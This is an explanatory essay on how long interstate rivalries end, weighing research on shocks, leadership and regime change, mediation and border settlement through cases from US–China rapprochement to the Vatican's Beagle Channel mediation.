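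The American government also wanted better relations, because it was trying to get out of Vietnam and a China hostile to Moscow could be useful against the Soviet Union. In July 1969 President Nixon eased restrictions on travel to China and on buying Chinese goods, and late that year he ended the permanent naval patrol in the Taiwan Strait. China released two American yachtsmen that December. In 1971 it invited an American table tennis team and then received Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, in secret. Nixon went to Beijing in February 1972.

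The United States and China did not settle their dispute over Taiwan. In the communiqué from Nixon's 1972 visit, each side stated its own position on the island, and they did not establish full diplomatic relations until 1979. Both accepted this because the dispute now mattered less to them than the Soviet threat. A shared enemy can therefore lead two rivals to stop acting as enemies even if the original issue is unresolved and neither has changed its political system.

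A defender of the theory could reply that the 1969 border fighting was itself a shock. Mansour and Thompson define a shock more broadly than Diehl and Goertz do, as any abrupt and significant change in a physical, social, political or economic system. Their examples include economic crises, interstate wars and revolutions in other countries. Under this definition, the fighting could count, as could the violence of China's Cultural Revolution in the years just before.

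The theory survives under the broader definition but becomes very hard to test. Nearly every decade contains an economic crisis, a war or a revolution that affects one of two rivals. The share of years in a shock window would then approach 100 percent, so finding a shock before the end of a rivalry would be almost no evidence that the shock helped end it. The same problem would arise if AI developers cooperated and someone then picked one of the AI incidents of 2026 as the shock that made it possible. A researcher needs to decide what counts as a shock before looking at how the rivalry turned out.

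Britain and France similarly drew together before the First World War, as Germany built a large fleet. They had already been allies in the Crimean War in the 1850s, and their agreement of 1904 mostly settled colonial disputes, above all over Egypt and Morocco, but the German threat gave them a strong reason to keep to it. The Strategy Bridge's *Great Strategic Rivalries*, an essay by the military historian James Lacey, therefore oversimplifies when it credits the single German decision to build a fleet with ending more than 800 years of Anglo-French enmity. The essay draws on studies of rivalries spanning 2,500 years by more than a dozen historians, and Lacey concludes that shocks can act as a catalyst for the end of one rivalry and the start of another.

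The statistical evidence on shared threats is less clear than these cases. Cox lists new or mutual threats among the factors researchers have found significant, but Bennett's model gave no firm result on security. A reconciliation based on a common enemy may also end once that enemy is gone. The Soviet collapse accounts for many of the supposed endings in Diehl and Goertz's data, but it also removed the main reason for Washington and Beijing to overlook their differences. Under Echevarria's dating, they were rivals again by 1996.

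### What has to follow a shock

The number of shocks predicts little, partly because a shock can make an enemy look either less or more dangerous. Mansour and Thompson expect a shock to help end a rivalry if it reduces the importance of an old threat, and to help start one if it creates a new threat. They also expect several shocks close together to have a larger effect. Between 1988 and 1991, Iran and Saudi Arabia experienced the end of the Iran–Iraq War, the death of Ayatollah Khomeini, the end of the Cold War and the Gulf War, and relations between them improved for a while. Even then, a shock only creates some potential for change, which the rivals may or may not act on.

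In *How Rivalries End*, Thompson, Ganguly and Rasler (2013) studied 32 attempts at de-escalation in ten trouble spots, including Egypt and Israel, India and Pakistan, and the two Koreas, to find out what ending a rivalry requires besides a shock. In the successful cases, a shock first overcame the inertia of existing policy. Leaders then came to see the other side as less threatening or less competitive. When one side made a conciliatory move, the other responded in kind, and both kept working to avoid conflict after the hostilities stopped.

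This account centers on revised expectations. Governments in a long rivalry expect hostility, so they interpret a friendly offer as a trick or a sign of weakness. A shock can make that expectation hard to maintain. According to Mansour and Thompson's summary of the research, the shocks most likely to do so are defeat in war, a major loss of capability, and a radical regime change that brings in leaders with different preferences.

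Egypt and Israel went through these steps at different times. After its defeat in 1967, as Cox recounts, Egypt moved toward a less hostile policy, and Nasser was able to remove some hard-liners from his government. Israel had just won easily, so its expectations did not change. It did not respond, and the rivalry continued. Israel won again in October 1973, but the Arab armies fought much better than its officials had expected, and several years of economic trouble followed. Israel reciprocated only after that. The two governments signed two limited agreements to separate their forces, and a peace treaty in 1979.

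Continued effort also mattered. Egypt recalled its ambassador in 1982, after Israel had invaded Lebanon, but kept the treaty. Researchers still disagree about whether the rivalry is over. In one list based on disputes, it ended more than four decades ago. Mansour and Thompson classify it as de-escalated but not terminated, because neither side seems to rule out another conflict.

Rasler (2000), in *Shocks, Expectancy Revision, and the De-escalation of Protracted Conflicts*, tested an earlier version of this account on relations between Israel and the Palestinians from 1979 to 1998. Rasler used event data and examined how shocks affected the thinking of the main decision-makers. Shocks alone did not always change either side's expectations or strategy. Agreements became more frequent over the long term when shocks coincided with reciprocity, third-party pressure and leaders willing to promote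 a new policy. The combination of a shock and such a leader seemed the crucial first step. Shocks also weakened institutional obstacles on both sides before the Oslo Accords of 1993.

Rasler also concludes that without shocks, inertia would have kept leaders from trying risky new policies. A single conflict with many shocks is a weak basis for that conclusion, since there is little to compare it with. The study also measures how often agreements occurred, not whether hostility ended. The second Palestinian uprising began in September 2000, less than two years after the period it covers.

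*How Rivalries End* also has a problem, because under Thompson's definition of rivalry, a change in how two governments see each other is part of the ending and can't also be an independent cause of it. This objection doesn't apply to reciprocity in the same way, because a researcher can observe whether a government answered an offer before knowing how the rivalry turned out. Failed attempts to end a rivalry are especially useful evidence. Egypt changed its policy after 1967, but Israel did not respond, and the two countries were at war in 1973.

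Researchers have since added 20 elements to the basic sequence, as alternative kinds of shock, other reasons for changed perceptions, or conditions that help the process along. The expanded model can cover many different rivalries, including the one between Britain and the United States that ended in the early twentieth century, but it is hard to think of a case that would contradict it. The simple four-part version is easier to test, and the events of 1969 to 1972 fit only part of it. Washington and Beijing revised their expectations and answered each other's signals without any upheaval that Diehl and Goertz would have counted as a shock. A shock is therefore better understood as a common way for this process to start than as a requirement for it.

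## Changes of leader, coalition and regime

In December 1978 Argentina's military government nearly went to war with Chile over three small islands at the mouth of the Beagle Channel. Raúl Alfonsín, an elected civilian, replaced the generals in December 1983, and within a year his government had signed a treaty that left the islands to Chile. Alfonsín may have wanted peace more than the generals did. His supporters also had less to gain from a quarrel with Chile than the armed forces did. And Argentina again had a congress and elections, which may have made its promises seem more likely to last. The president, the groups behind him and the institutions all changed at once, so it is impossible to tell from this case alone which change mattered.

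Researchers also often used a change of regime as a sign that a new group had come to power, although either can happen without the other.

### What each change could do

A new leader may have different beliefs about the enemy and has no record of hostile decisions to defend. Anwar Sadat, who became president of Egypt when Gamal Abdel Nasser died in 1970, had been Nasser's vice president but was much more interested than Nasser in a compromise with Israel. A few months into his presidency, Sadat surprised two American diplomats with a detailed plan for an accord that would reopen the Suez Canal (Goldfien 2025, *To Agree or Not to Agree*). However, a leader's successor may not share the same views. Hosni Mubarak kept the peace treaty after Sadat's assassination in 1981, but Israel could not have counted on that when it agreed to give up the Sinai Peninsula.

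A new coalition can change policy even if the new leader thinks like the old one. Every leader depends on some groups to stay in power, such as a party's voters or the army, and these groups don't gain or lose equally from a rivalry. Officers may get larger budgets and faster promotion, while exporters lose a market. A leader who depends on exporters has more reason to settle than one who depends on officers.

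*Measuring change in source of leader support* (Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura, 2016) covers all countries with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2008. It records a change when a new leader relies on different groups to stay in power than the predecessor did. Such changes are more common in democracies. But even in dictatorships they often happen without a coup or large institutional change, so researchers can in principle separate changes in leader support from changes in institutions.

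A state's institutions are the rules for choosing its leaders and limiting what they can do. New institutions may bind the next leader as well as the present one, so they could reduce the commitment problem in a way that a friendly president can't. Companies have similar layers, since a new chief executive may answer to the same board and investors.

### New supporters or new institutions

In *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry*, Rooney (2018) used the data on leaders' supporters to test whether a new coalition helps end rivalries. The probability of termination rose "dramatically" when one of the rivals had a new coalition. Regime transitions had a separate effect. Rooney therefore thinks earlier researchers, who used regime transitions as a proxy for a new ruling group, were partly measuring something else. This also affects how to interpret Bennett's finding that domestic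 politics matters.

Even if a new coalition dramatically raised the chance that a rivalry would end, most rivalries would continue, because few end in any given year. The White House changed party five times during the Cold War, in 1953, 1961, 1969, 1977 and 1981. If a new coalition had tripled the chance of an ending from 4 to 12 percent each time, the rivalry would still have had a 53 percent chance of surviving all five changes. A rivalry that outlasts several changes of party is therefore very weak evidence against Rooney.

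*A certain gamble* (Saunders, 2023) comes close to the opposite conclusion. Saunders studied rivalry terminations from 1919 to 2010 and found that institutional reform in one rival makes termination more likely, whatever the two states are quarreling about. Changes in the leader's coalition and irregular changes of leader, such as coups, had no effect. Saunders argues that a conciliatory leader may be insincere or may soon be gone, whereas a fundamental reform changes the leadership's options and is hard to undo, so the other side can risk cooperating.

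This explanation fits one part of the result less well. Prins and Daxecker had found that changes toward democracy help end rivalries, but Saunders found that reform in any direction does, including toward autocracy. A new parliament with power over war and treaties would understandably reassure a neighbor, but it is harder to see why the neighbor would feel safer when a dictator abolishes one. Perhaps states tend to rebuild their institutions after a crisis that has also weakened them, and their rivals relax because they are weaker.

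Being certain about a rival's new institutions can also mean being certain that it will be hostile. Iran's 1979 revolution replaced a monarchy that had worked closely with the United States and Israel, and the Islamic Republic became an enemy of both. *Only Friends Can Betray You* describes this pattern, in which upheaval turns partners into rivals. A large reform may mainly make past relations a poor guide to future ones, which can help enemies reconcile but puts friendships at risk.

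The Iranian case also suggests how Rooney and Saunders could disagree while using similar data. QoG's *Whether the regime type of the state changed in the year* explains that the dataset on leaders' supporters records a regime transition only when a state moves from autocracy to democracy or the reverse. Iran went from one kind of autocracy to another, so its revolution would appear as a new coalition without a regime transition. Saunders counts this kind of change as institutional. If Rooney's models did not, their estimate of the effect of new coalitions would include some of the effect of new institutions.

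A new coalition may well make a government want peace, while new institutions make its rival believe that it does. This would reconcile the two studies, but coalition change should then have had at least some effect in Saunders's data. A small effect could be hard to detect, since terminations are rare. Comparing years with a new coalition but no institutional reform to years with neither would settle the matter. Until someone publishes that comparison, the case for institutional change is stronger, because both studies found that it had an effect, while the effect of a new coalition seems to depend on how one measures institutions.

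### Why leaders in office seldom make peace

A costly rivalry needs new leaders, coalitions or institutions to end it only if something stops the current leaders from ending it themselves. One obstacle is the risk of losing office. In *When Doves Cry*, Colaresi (2004) studied how long leaders of rival states stayed in office between 1950 and 1990. He used event history models, which treat the loss of office much as hazard models of rivalry treat the end of a rivalry. Leaders who offered cooperation that the rival did not return were more likely to lose power than leaders who took a harder line.

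Leaders are penalized for cooperation that the rival does not reciprocate, so their decision depends on what they expect the rival to do. Suppose a prime minister has a 70 percent chance of staying in office by remaining hostile. An offer to cooperate would raise this to 80 percent if the rival reciprocated and lower it to 50 percent if the rival ignored it. The prime minister gains from making the offer only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to reciprocate. At even odds, the offer would reduce the chance of staying in office to 65 percent, so a leader who cares mainly about office will not make it. The rival's leader may be making the same calculation.

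Colaresi's estimate may understate the danger for a typical leader. Leaders choose when to make offers, and Goldfien cites research suggesting that dovish leaders approach a rival when they are comfortably ahead in the polls. If so, most of the offers in the data came from leaders secure enough to stay in office if an offer failed.

Hawks may find it easier to take the risk. Voters know less about a foreign enemy than their government does, and they may suspect that a dove would seek peace whether or not the time was right. They are more likely to believe a known hardliner who says that a deal is safe. Approval of Jimmy Carter's policy toward the Soviet Union fell as he sought cooperation, while approval of Ronald Reagan's rose sharply once he engaged with Moscow more vigorously. In Kenneth Schultz's model of the same problem, which Cox summarizes, a "moderate hawk" is the leader most likely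 to start a lasting peace.

Goldfien argues that this advantage exists only where voters can remove the leader. An autocrat doesn't have to persuade the public, so a dovish one can make peace without public support. Sadat's foreign ministers resigned over his peace policy, and he continued it without them. Menachem Begin, the hardline Israeli prime minister who signed the treaty with Sadat, did need public support. Many Israelis reasoned that if even Begin accepted the concessions, there must be no alternative. Sadat also thought Begin could persuade them.

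Goldfien's two cases, Egypt and Israel in the 1970s and the end of the Cold War, each paired an elected hawk with an autocratic dove and ended in rapprochement. They are good evidence of how such a pair can work, but they can't establish that it succeeds more often than other pairs, because Goldfien did not compare it with pairs that failed. The American opening to China fits the pattern only in part. Richard Nixon was an elected hawk, and Mao Zedong told him that he preferred dealing with rightists, but Mao was not a dove.

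### New leaders and the temptation to bluff

A change of leader can also make war more likely, a problem political scientists call the turnover trap. A foreign government doesn't know how much a new leader is willing to risk, and may provoke a crisis to find out. Even a new leader who badly wants to avoid war has reason to act tough, because a reputation for weakness would invite years of demands. Each side may then take risks it would avoid if it knew the other better.

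Wu, Licht and Wolford (2021) argue in *Same as the Old Boss?* that the trap arises only when the rival is unsure of the new leader's resolve and both sides expect to deal with each other for a long time. On the second condition, Ratner writes in *The Leftovers* that a leader who won't be around for long gains little from risking a war to build a reputation.

In a democracy, the most dangerous new leader is one from the opposition, because that leader has a fixed term ahead and different supporters from the last one. In an autocracy, the most dangerous is an heir who takes over the old ruler's coalition and is secure enough to plan ahead and free enough to change the old policy. An autocrat who has just seized power is less dangerous because enemies at home are usually the more pressing concern.

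Wu and her co-authors tested this on strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007. Disputes were less likely to escalate the longer a leader had been in office, but only for these two types. In *Turnover test*, Binghamton University's summary of the research, Amanda Licht attributes the decline to learning, since each side comes to know what the other will do. But if leaders who stumble into wars tend to lose office, those who remain after several years will be a more cautious group, which could explain part of the decline even if nobody has learned anything. Licht's example of the trap is the exchange of threats in 2017 between Donald Trump, who had just taken the presidency from the other party, and Kim Jong Un, who had inherited power from his father.

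Rooney links the end of rivalries to the same type of democratic turnover that Wu and her co-authors find most dangerous. These results are compatible, because a leader with new supporters may be more likely than their predecessor both to make peace and to let a dispute escalate. A government that hopes to end a rivalry with such a leader would do well to avoid testing them in their first year.

The prospect of a new leader can calm a rivalry before the change happens. PRI (2021) describes the political scientist Robert Schub's argument that a government whose rival is about to change leaders should keep the peace with the current leader, because the next one may be easier to live with. If not, the weapons the government bought in the meantime to maintain the balance of power will still be useful.

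### Failure abroad and failure at home

New leaders often keep old policies, so a change of leader may not end a rivalry. In *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don't—End*, Cox argues that doves gain control of policy only after at least one of the states has failed badly at home and abroad. A government that loses a war but is secure at home can risk trying again, and one that faces unrest at home but is winning abroad has little reason to give up a successful policy. When policy fails in both places, hawks lose influence and the leader needs the resources that the rivalry consumes. In support, Cox cites research by Chiozza and Goemans showing that leaders at high risk of losing office are less likely than secure ones to start wars.

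Peru and Chile had disputed the provinces of Tacna and Arica since a war that began in 1879. Augusto Leguía took power in Peru in 1919, during a difficult period at home, and hoped to win the provinces by arbitration. Peru lost, but by then Leguía had removed the opponents of peace from his government, so he was free to negotiate. Chile wasted its legal victory by obstructing the local vote it had supported. It was also diplomatically isolated after staying out of the First World War, and the old elite had blocked reforms that poorer Chileans were demanding. General Carlos Ibáñez came to power amid this turmoil and rebuilt the political system. In 1929 he reached a settlement with Peru that gave it Tacna and let Chile keep Arica.

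Double failure did not always have the same result. Ecuador had a revolution in 1925, after an agreement with Colombia had gone badly for it, and began to soften its position toward Peru. But Peru had obtained much of the land it wanted through its own deal with Colombia and saw little reason to bargain. In Syria, Hafiz al-Asad defeated a more radical rival in the power struggle after the 1967 war, and policy became more moderate, but Syria and Israel still did not agree on a peace treaty. Cox therefore claims only that double failure is necessary.

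Four cases are too few to establish even that, and "failure" can be defined loosely. Cox counts the 1973 war, which Israel won, among the disappointments that changed Israeli policy. That is a fair reading of how Israelis felt, but most governments in a long rivalry have some recent disappointment abroad and some trouble at home, so the theory is as hard to test as one that relies on a broad definition of shocks.

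### The order of events at the end of the Cold War

The end of the Cold War is a useful test because the Soviet leader, coalition and institutions changed at different times.

| Date | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| January 1981 | Reagan, a critic of détente, succeeds Carter | American leader and coalition |
| November 1982 | Andropov succeeds Brezhnev | Soviet leader |
| February 1984 | Chernenko succeeds Andropov | Soviet leader |
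| March 1985 | Gorbachev succeeds Chernenko | Soviet leader |
| July 1985 | Shevardnadze replaces Gromyko as foreign minister | Senior Soviet officials |
| December 1987 | Treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles | De-escalation |
| May 1988 | Soviet troops begin to leave Afghanistan | De-escalation |
| March 1989 | Contested elections to a new Soviet congress | Soviet institutions |
| March 1990 | The Communist Party loses its legal monopoly on power | Soviet institutions |
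| December 1991 | Gorbachev resigns and the Soviet Union dissolves | Soviet leader, coalition and institutions |

De-escalation began after a change of leader, well before any fundamental change in Soviet institutions. But the Soviet Union had three new leaders in under three years, and relations with Washington improved substantially only after the third took office. A model with a single effect for every change of leader would average Gorbachev with Andropov and Chernenko, so the estimated effect would be weak even if Gorbachev's arrival was decisive.

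The same party elite that had chosen his predecessors chose Gorbachev, so his rise was not a change of coalition as Mattes and her co-authors define it. The elite also did not pick him to make peace with the United States. Andrei Gromyko, a hardliner who had been foreign minister since 1957, nominated him. Less than four months later, Gorbachev moved Gromyko out of the ministry, which an American official called a "brilliant tactical move" because it put Gorbachev in direct charge of foreign policy. Gorbachev then surrounded himself with advisers who favored cooperation, so if there was a new coalition in Moscow, he assembled it after taking office.

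The American coalition did change in 1981, but relations were worse for several years afterward. The turnover trap roughly predicts this for a president from the opposing party, and Reagan called for dialogue in January 1984, before Gorbachev took power. The trap fits the Soviet side much less well. As an heir to an autocratic coalition, Gorbachev was the type of leader with the most reason to bluff, but he made concessions.

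Colaresi's penalty for cooperation that a rival does not return did not stop Gorbachev either. In August 1985 he suspended Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. It refused, but he kept the suspension going for a year and a half and stayed in power. This supports Goldfien's view that autocratic doves have more freedom, since Soviet voters could not punish him for the failed offer.

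The Soviet Union also had both kinds of failure that Cox describes, a war in Afghanistan that it could not win and a stagnating economy. Both were visible by the early 1980s, yet policy hardly changed under Andropov and Chernenko. These failures probably explain why Gorbachev met so little resistance to reform, but not why the change came in 1985 rather than three years earlier. The timing had more to do with the deaths of Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko.

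Saunders's theory may explain the end of the rivalry better than the de-escalation that came before it. The missile treaty came more than a year before the elections of 1989, so major cooperation did not require institutional reform. But the Soviet political system was changing fast by 1989, when, according to a judgment Goldfien quotes, the "process of reassurance was essentially completed". The reforms may therefore have helped turn better relations into the end of the rivalry. Goldfien also notes that Gorbachev's earlier domestic reforms, which loosened censorship and began to restructure the economy, helped convince foreigners that he could be trusted. That supports a weaker version of Saunders's argument, in which changes at home reassure a rival well before they become hard to reverse.

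The Soviet state collapsed too late to have ended its confrontation with the United States, which was already over when Russia got a new leader, a new coalition and new institutions at the end of 1991. *Perestroika's Demise* (Hahn 2015) describes the collapse as a revolution from above, led by one part of the elite against another. In The World (2013), Boris Kapustin of Yale University says that powerful officials decided the struggle between Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin by moving to Yeltsin's side. The changes of 1991 did not guarantee a lasting peace, since by Echevarria's dating Russia and the United States were rivals again after 2007.

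## Mediation by outsiders and settlement of the disputed issue

Two governments that both want peace can still fail to make it, either because they misjudge what the other would accept or because they agree on terms but don't trust each other to keep them. Much of what third parties do to help addresses only the misjudgments.

### What a third party can do

*On Dangerous Ground* (Rider and Owsiak, 2021) explains why rivals know so little about each other's limits. A government that seems stronger or more determined than it is will get better terms, so every negotiator has a reason to exaggerate, and each knows the other is doing it. A mediator who carries messages and questions both sides in private may get more honest answers than they would give each other. The mediator can also propose a compromise that neither side wants to be the first to suggest.

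Carrying messages doesn't make either side's promises more reliable, so it can't solve a commitment problem, but other kinds of help might.

| What the third party does | Effect on a lack of information | Effect on a commitment problem |
|---|---|---|
| Carries messages | Helps | None |
| Proposes terms | Helps | Helps if the terms keep the deal from shifting power |
| Applies pressure | Little | Helps only while the pressure lasts |
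| Verifies compliance | Reveals cheating | Helps if the other side has time to react |
| Guarantees the deal | Little | Helps if both sides expect the guarantor to act |

Take the earlier example of two states, A and B, that could split a territory worth 100 evenly today. In ten years B will be strong enough for war to be worth 70 to it, so it will no longer be content with 50. A mediator can help the two find the even split but can't change the 70. Suppose a guarantor would impose a cost g on B for breaking the deal, and B thinks the chance that it will really do so is q. B keeps the deal if

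70 − q·g ≤ 50, or q·g ≥ 20.

If B is sure the guarantor will act, the guarantor needs to threaten a penalty of only 20, but if B thinks the chance is one in two, the penalty has to be 40. The guarantor's promise can therefore have the same problem as B's.

Argentina, Brazil, Chile and the United States guaranteed the border treaty that Peru and Ecuador signed in 1942, but the two countries still fought over the border in 1981 and 1995. The guarantors were more useful after the 1995 war. They sent observers to watch the two armies separate, and in 1998 they wrote the final terms, which both congresses had agreed in advance to accept.

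Verification is also limited because it can reveal a violation but not reverse it. If India withdrew from the heights of the Siachen Glacier and Pakistani troops climbed onto them, observers could report it, but India would still have to dislodge the troops. The same limit applies to a government or outside evaluator that tests AI developers' models and shares the results, since it is also supplying information.

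### What the mediation data show

In chapter 10 of their book, Diehl and Goertz studied 555 rivalries between 1946 and 1992 and recorded 618 mediation attempts. Third parties mediated in 23 of the 35 enduring rivalries (66 percent). Mediation had no significant effect on whether the rivals later went to war, although it was associated with a delay of about six years before their next militarized dispute.

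A six-year gap between disputes is long for enduring rivals, but a researcher who requires ten years without a dispute would not yet count the rivalry as over.

The finding on war is weaker than it sounds, partly because the sample is small. If mediation cut the risk of another war from 50 percent to 25 percent, a comparison of 23 mediated rivalries with 12 others would detect the difference at most about a third of the time. Researchers can get more observations by comparing individual disputes, but disputes within one rivalry aren't independent.

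A larger problem is the selection effect. Mediators tend to go where the danger is greatest, so the conflicts they handle would have turned out worse than average even without mediation. Suppose there are 100 dangerous rivalries, each with a 60 percent chance of war in the next decade, and 100 mild ones, each with a 10 percent chance. Suppose also that mediation cuts the risk by a quarter in both groups. If mediators go to 80 of the dangerous rivalries and 20 of the mild ones, about 37.5 percent of the mediated rivalries will have a war, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Mediation would look harmful even though it lowered the risk in both groups.

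In *Overcoming obstacles to peace*, Gartner and Bercovitch (2006) found that, among more than 1,400 settlements, those that mediators had helped to reach were more likely to be short-lived, except where nonstate actors were involved. They attribute this to mediators getting tough cases, and argue that mediation itself makes agreements last longer by helping to resolve the underlying issues.

One of their methods estimates which conflicts attract mediators, then corrects the results for that selection. This kind of correction is most reliable when something draws mediators to a conflict without affecting how it turns out. Such factors may exist, since Greig (2005) found in *Stepping Into the Fray* that the conditions that bring mediators to enduring rivals don't match those that the literature associates with success.

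Selection can also make mediation look more effective than it is. If mediators arrive during an unusually bad crisis, some of the six-year delay may be a lull that would have come anyway. So the data don't show that mediation fails to prevent wars, but they are also weak evidence that it delays them.

### Waiting for the right moment

Many diplomats believe that mediation fails mainly because it comes at the wrong time. Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, calls a conflict ripe when both sides see themselves in a "mutually hurting stalemate" and see a way out. In such a stalemate, neither side can escalate to victory and both find the deadlock painful, though not necessarily equally. To see a way out, each side needs only a sense that a solution is possible and that the other side is willing to look for it, not a specific solution in mind. A recent or narrowly avoided catastrophe often makes the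 pain clearer, but the definition doesn't require one.

Chester Crocker, an American diplomat, spent years trying to arrange the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola and South African troops from Namibia. He thought the situation ripened in the second half of 1987. Both sides then escalated, fought to a draw by mid-1988, and signed an agreement that December.

For Zartman, ripeness depends only on the parties' perceptions. Two governments can suffer terrible losses without being ripe for talks if each still expects to win. This makes ripeness hard to observe, and critics complain that people call a moment ripe only after talks succeed, and say the mediator came too early when they fail. *Evaluating "Ripeness" and "Hurting Stalemate" in Mediated International Conflicts* (Schrodt, Yilmaz and Gerner, 2003) quotes Jeffrey Rubin's version of the complaint, that a ripe moment exists "by definition,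 when efforts at de-escalation are successful".

Zartman replies that a researcher can look for ripeness without knowing the outcome, for example in leaders' statements that they can't endure the conflict any longer or that they could make a deal with the other side. This is a fair answer if someone codes the statements in advance. He also claims only that ripeness is necessary for serious negotiations to begin, not that they will then succeed. But he excludes talks that one side uses to rest its army or satisfy outsiders, so a defender of the theory could dismiss most counterexamples as insincere.

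Schrodt and colleagues tried to find a measure of a hurting stalemate that doesn't depend on the outcome. They used monthly counts of events in news reports on the Balkans, West Africa, and Israel's conflicts with Lebanon and with the Palestinians. The best sign of a stalemate was a long-term change in the amount of conflict over many months, not the level of violence at the time. This measure was correlated with the start of negotiations and declined significantly after them. However, the lags were much longer in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict than in the other three. To use the measure, a mediator would need to know the right lag beforehand, and four conflicts are too few to show what it depends on.

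Greig (2001), in *Moments of Opportunity*, looked for ripeness in the circumstances surrounding mediation between enduring rivals, which a mediator could in principle check before starting. He found that the factors associated with short-term success differed significantly from those associated with longer-term improvement in the relationship. If that is right, there is no single ripe moment to wait for. Conditions that help a mediator get a ceasefire may do little to end the rivalry, and a mediator who fails to get a quick agreement may still have come at a good time for slower progress.

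### When neighbors settle their border

An outsider can also help by getting the rivals to settle their original dispute. Rivals dispute territory more than anything else. In a 2013 article, Owsiak and Rider found that rivalries between neighbors tend to end once the two states have settled their border. Their later book explains why some borders are much harder to settle than others.

Between 1960 and 1963, China moved to settle its borders with Burma, Mongolia, North Korea, Pakistan and Afghanistan. It reached agreements quickly and without violence, sometimes making large concessions. Yet it fought India in 1962, the Soviet Union in 1969 and Vietnam in 1979 in disputes that were at least partly about borders. Rider and Owsiak point out that the land in the violent disputes often held "power endowments", meaning valuable resources or a strong military position, such as a mountain pass.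 Gaining such land makes a state stronger, so dividing it creates a commitment problem even if both sides find the division fair.

Rider and Owsiak count a border as settled when the two states have signed agreements covering all of it. They don't measure whether the governments are satisfied, because satisfaction is hard to observe. They also don't treat an absence of fighting as a sign of settlement, because that would be circular in a study of whether settlement reduces conflict.

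A state would not sign a border agreement if it expected its neighbor to break it later from a stronger position, so by the time both sign, something must have made a later attempt to revise the border less attractive. *A Theory of Borders and Rivalry Termination*, a chapter of the book, suggests that the rivalry itself can do this, because each side uses the years of competition to consolidate its power until neither would gain much by reopening the agreement.

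But if the commitment problem has to be solved before anyone signs a treaty, whatever solved it may also end the rivalry. The treaty would then reflect better relations rather than cause them. Governments that no longer see each other as enemies will also find it easier to sign.

The order of events gives some evidence on whether settling a border helps end a rivalry. In another chapter, *An Empirical Evaluation of Borders and Rivalry Termination*, Rider and Owsiak find that after a border settlement, crises and disputes become shorter and less severe before the rivalry ends. This counts against the idea that governments sign only after their rivalry is over, but a slow improvement that began before the treaty could produce the same pattern. Some rivalries persist after the border is settled, and Rider and Owsiak say they don't yet know why.

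Owsiak, Diehl and Goertz (2017), in *Border settlement and the movement toward and from negative peace*, studied pairs of states from 1946 to 2001 and found that border settlement made a move from rivalry to negative peace more likely and a move back into rivalry less likely. If treaties had an effect of their own, we would expect this lower risk of relapse, because later governments would have one less thing to fight about. But pairs of states with better prospects for peace may simply be more likely to sign treaties. Rider and Owsiak describe their statistics as consistent with their theory and don't claim to have established causation, a limit that Beard also notes in a review of their book.

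Rider and Owsiak's results on outside help fit the distinction between information and commitment well. Within rivalries, negotiation and mediation generally made border settlement more likely, but not where the land had power endowments, meaning features that strengthen whoever holds it. Legal methods such as arbitration and court rulings helped in both situations, though more where the land had no such features. Rider and Owsiak explain that a legal ruling gives states more to lose by breaking the agreement.

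Selection could also explain some of this, because governments may go to court only when they are prepared to lose. Libya and Chad, for example, asked the International Court of Justice to decide who owned the Aouzou Strip, desert land thought to contain uranium. The court awarded it to Chad in 1994, and Libya withdrew its troops within months under United Nations observation. But Chad had badly defeated Libyan forces in 1987, so Libya had less reason to keep fighting by the time it accepted the court's decision.

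The losing state can also refuse to comply with a ruling. Argentina agreed in advance to be bound by an arbitration with Chile over the islands at the mouth of the Beagle Channel, but declared the result void after it lost.

### The Pope and the Beagle Channel

An 1881 treaty between Argentina and Chile gave Chile all the islands south of the Beagle Channel but didn't say where the channel ended in the east. Both countries therefore claimed three barren islands, Picton, Nueva and Lennox. The islands became more important in the twentieth century, as changes in the law of the sea allowed states to claim waters up to 200 miles from their coasts. Laudy's *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute* describes other interests that seemed to be at stake, including oil, fisheries, sea routes between the Atlantic and the Pacific, and both countries' claims in Antarctica.

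The British Crown, acting on the decision of five judges from the International Court of Justice, awarded the islands to Chile in 1977. Argentina rejected the award in January 1978, and direct talks failed that autumn. Argentina made clear that it would treat an appeal to the court as a cause for war. On December 12 the two foreign ministers took only minutes to agree on the Pope as mediator, but later that day Argentina's junta stripped President Jorge Videla of the authority to approve the choice.

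According to one report that Laudy cites, Argentina planned to invade the islands on December 22 but postponed the invasion for a day because of bad weather. On December 23 Pope John Paul II told both governments that he was sending an envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samoré. Samoré traveled between Buenos Aires and Santiago, at first passing on proposals and later drafting his own. On January 8, 1979, the foreign ministers met in Montevideo to sign a formal request for mediation. Samoré had added a promise to renounce force and withdraw troops, which he showed them only when they arrived. Argentina's representatives deliberated for some time before signing.

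The Vatican very probably prevented a war. Laudy interviewed negotiators from both countries, and all of them said the two countries would otherwise have fought. Arraes's *The Beagle crisis revisited, 1978* reaches the same conclusion from Brazilian diplomatic records. Negotiators may overrate the importance of their own negotiations, but American intelligence had also learned of the coming invasion around December 19, and the American ambassador in Chile warned the Vatican.

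Ending the dispute took almost six more years. In Rome, Samoré met the delegations separately, questioned them at length and began with easier subjects such as fishing and navigation, but they came no closer to agreement on the islands. In December 1980 the Pope presented a proposal under which Chile would keep all the islands, Argentina would control most of the surrounding sea, and the two would share its resources. Chile accepted within a month. *Beagle Channel Dispute* (Keesing's Record of World Events, 1981) reports that Argentina rejected the proposal on March 25, 1981, while Laudy writes that Argentina sent a note raising serious objections on March 17 and gave no formal reply.

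Samoré knew both positions well by then, so better information could not have produced a deal. Chile would rather go to court, even at the risk of war, than give up any island, and Argentina preferred war to getting none. As Laudy points out, no terms existed that both would accept. This was partly because of Argentine politics. Videla was relatively moderate, but he reportedly told the Pope's ambassador in 1978 that extremists in the junta would replace him if he didn't order the invasion.

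The mediator could still keep the dispute from getting worse. In 1981 the two countries arrested each other's officials and Argentina closed the border. Samoré set aside the question of the islands and spent months on the arrests, until both sides released their prisoners. In 1982 Argentina announced that it would not renew a treaty that allowed either country to take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Chile would have had to appeal to the court before the treaty expired or lose the chance, and an appeal could have led to war. After nine months of talks, both countries agreed to extend the treaty for this dispute alone.

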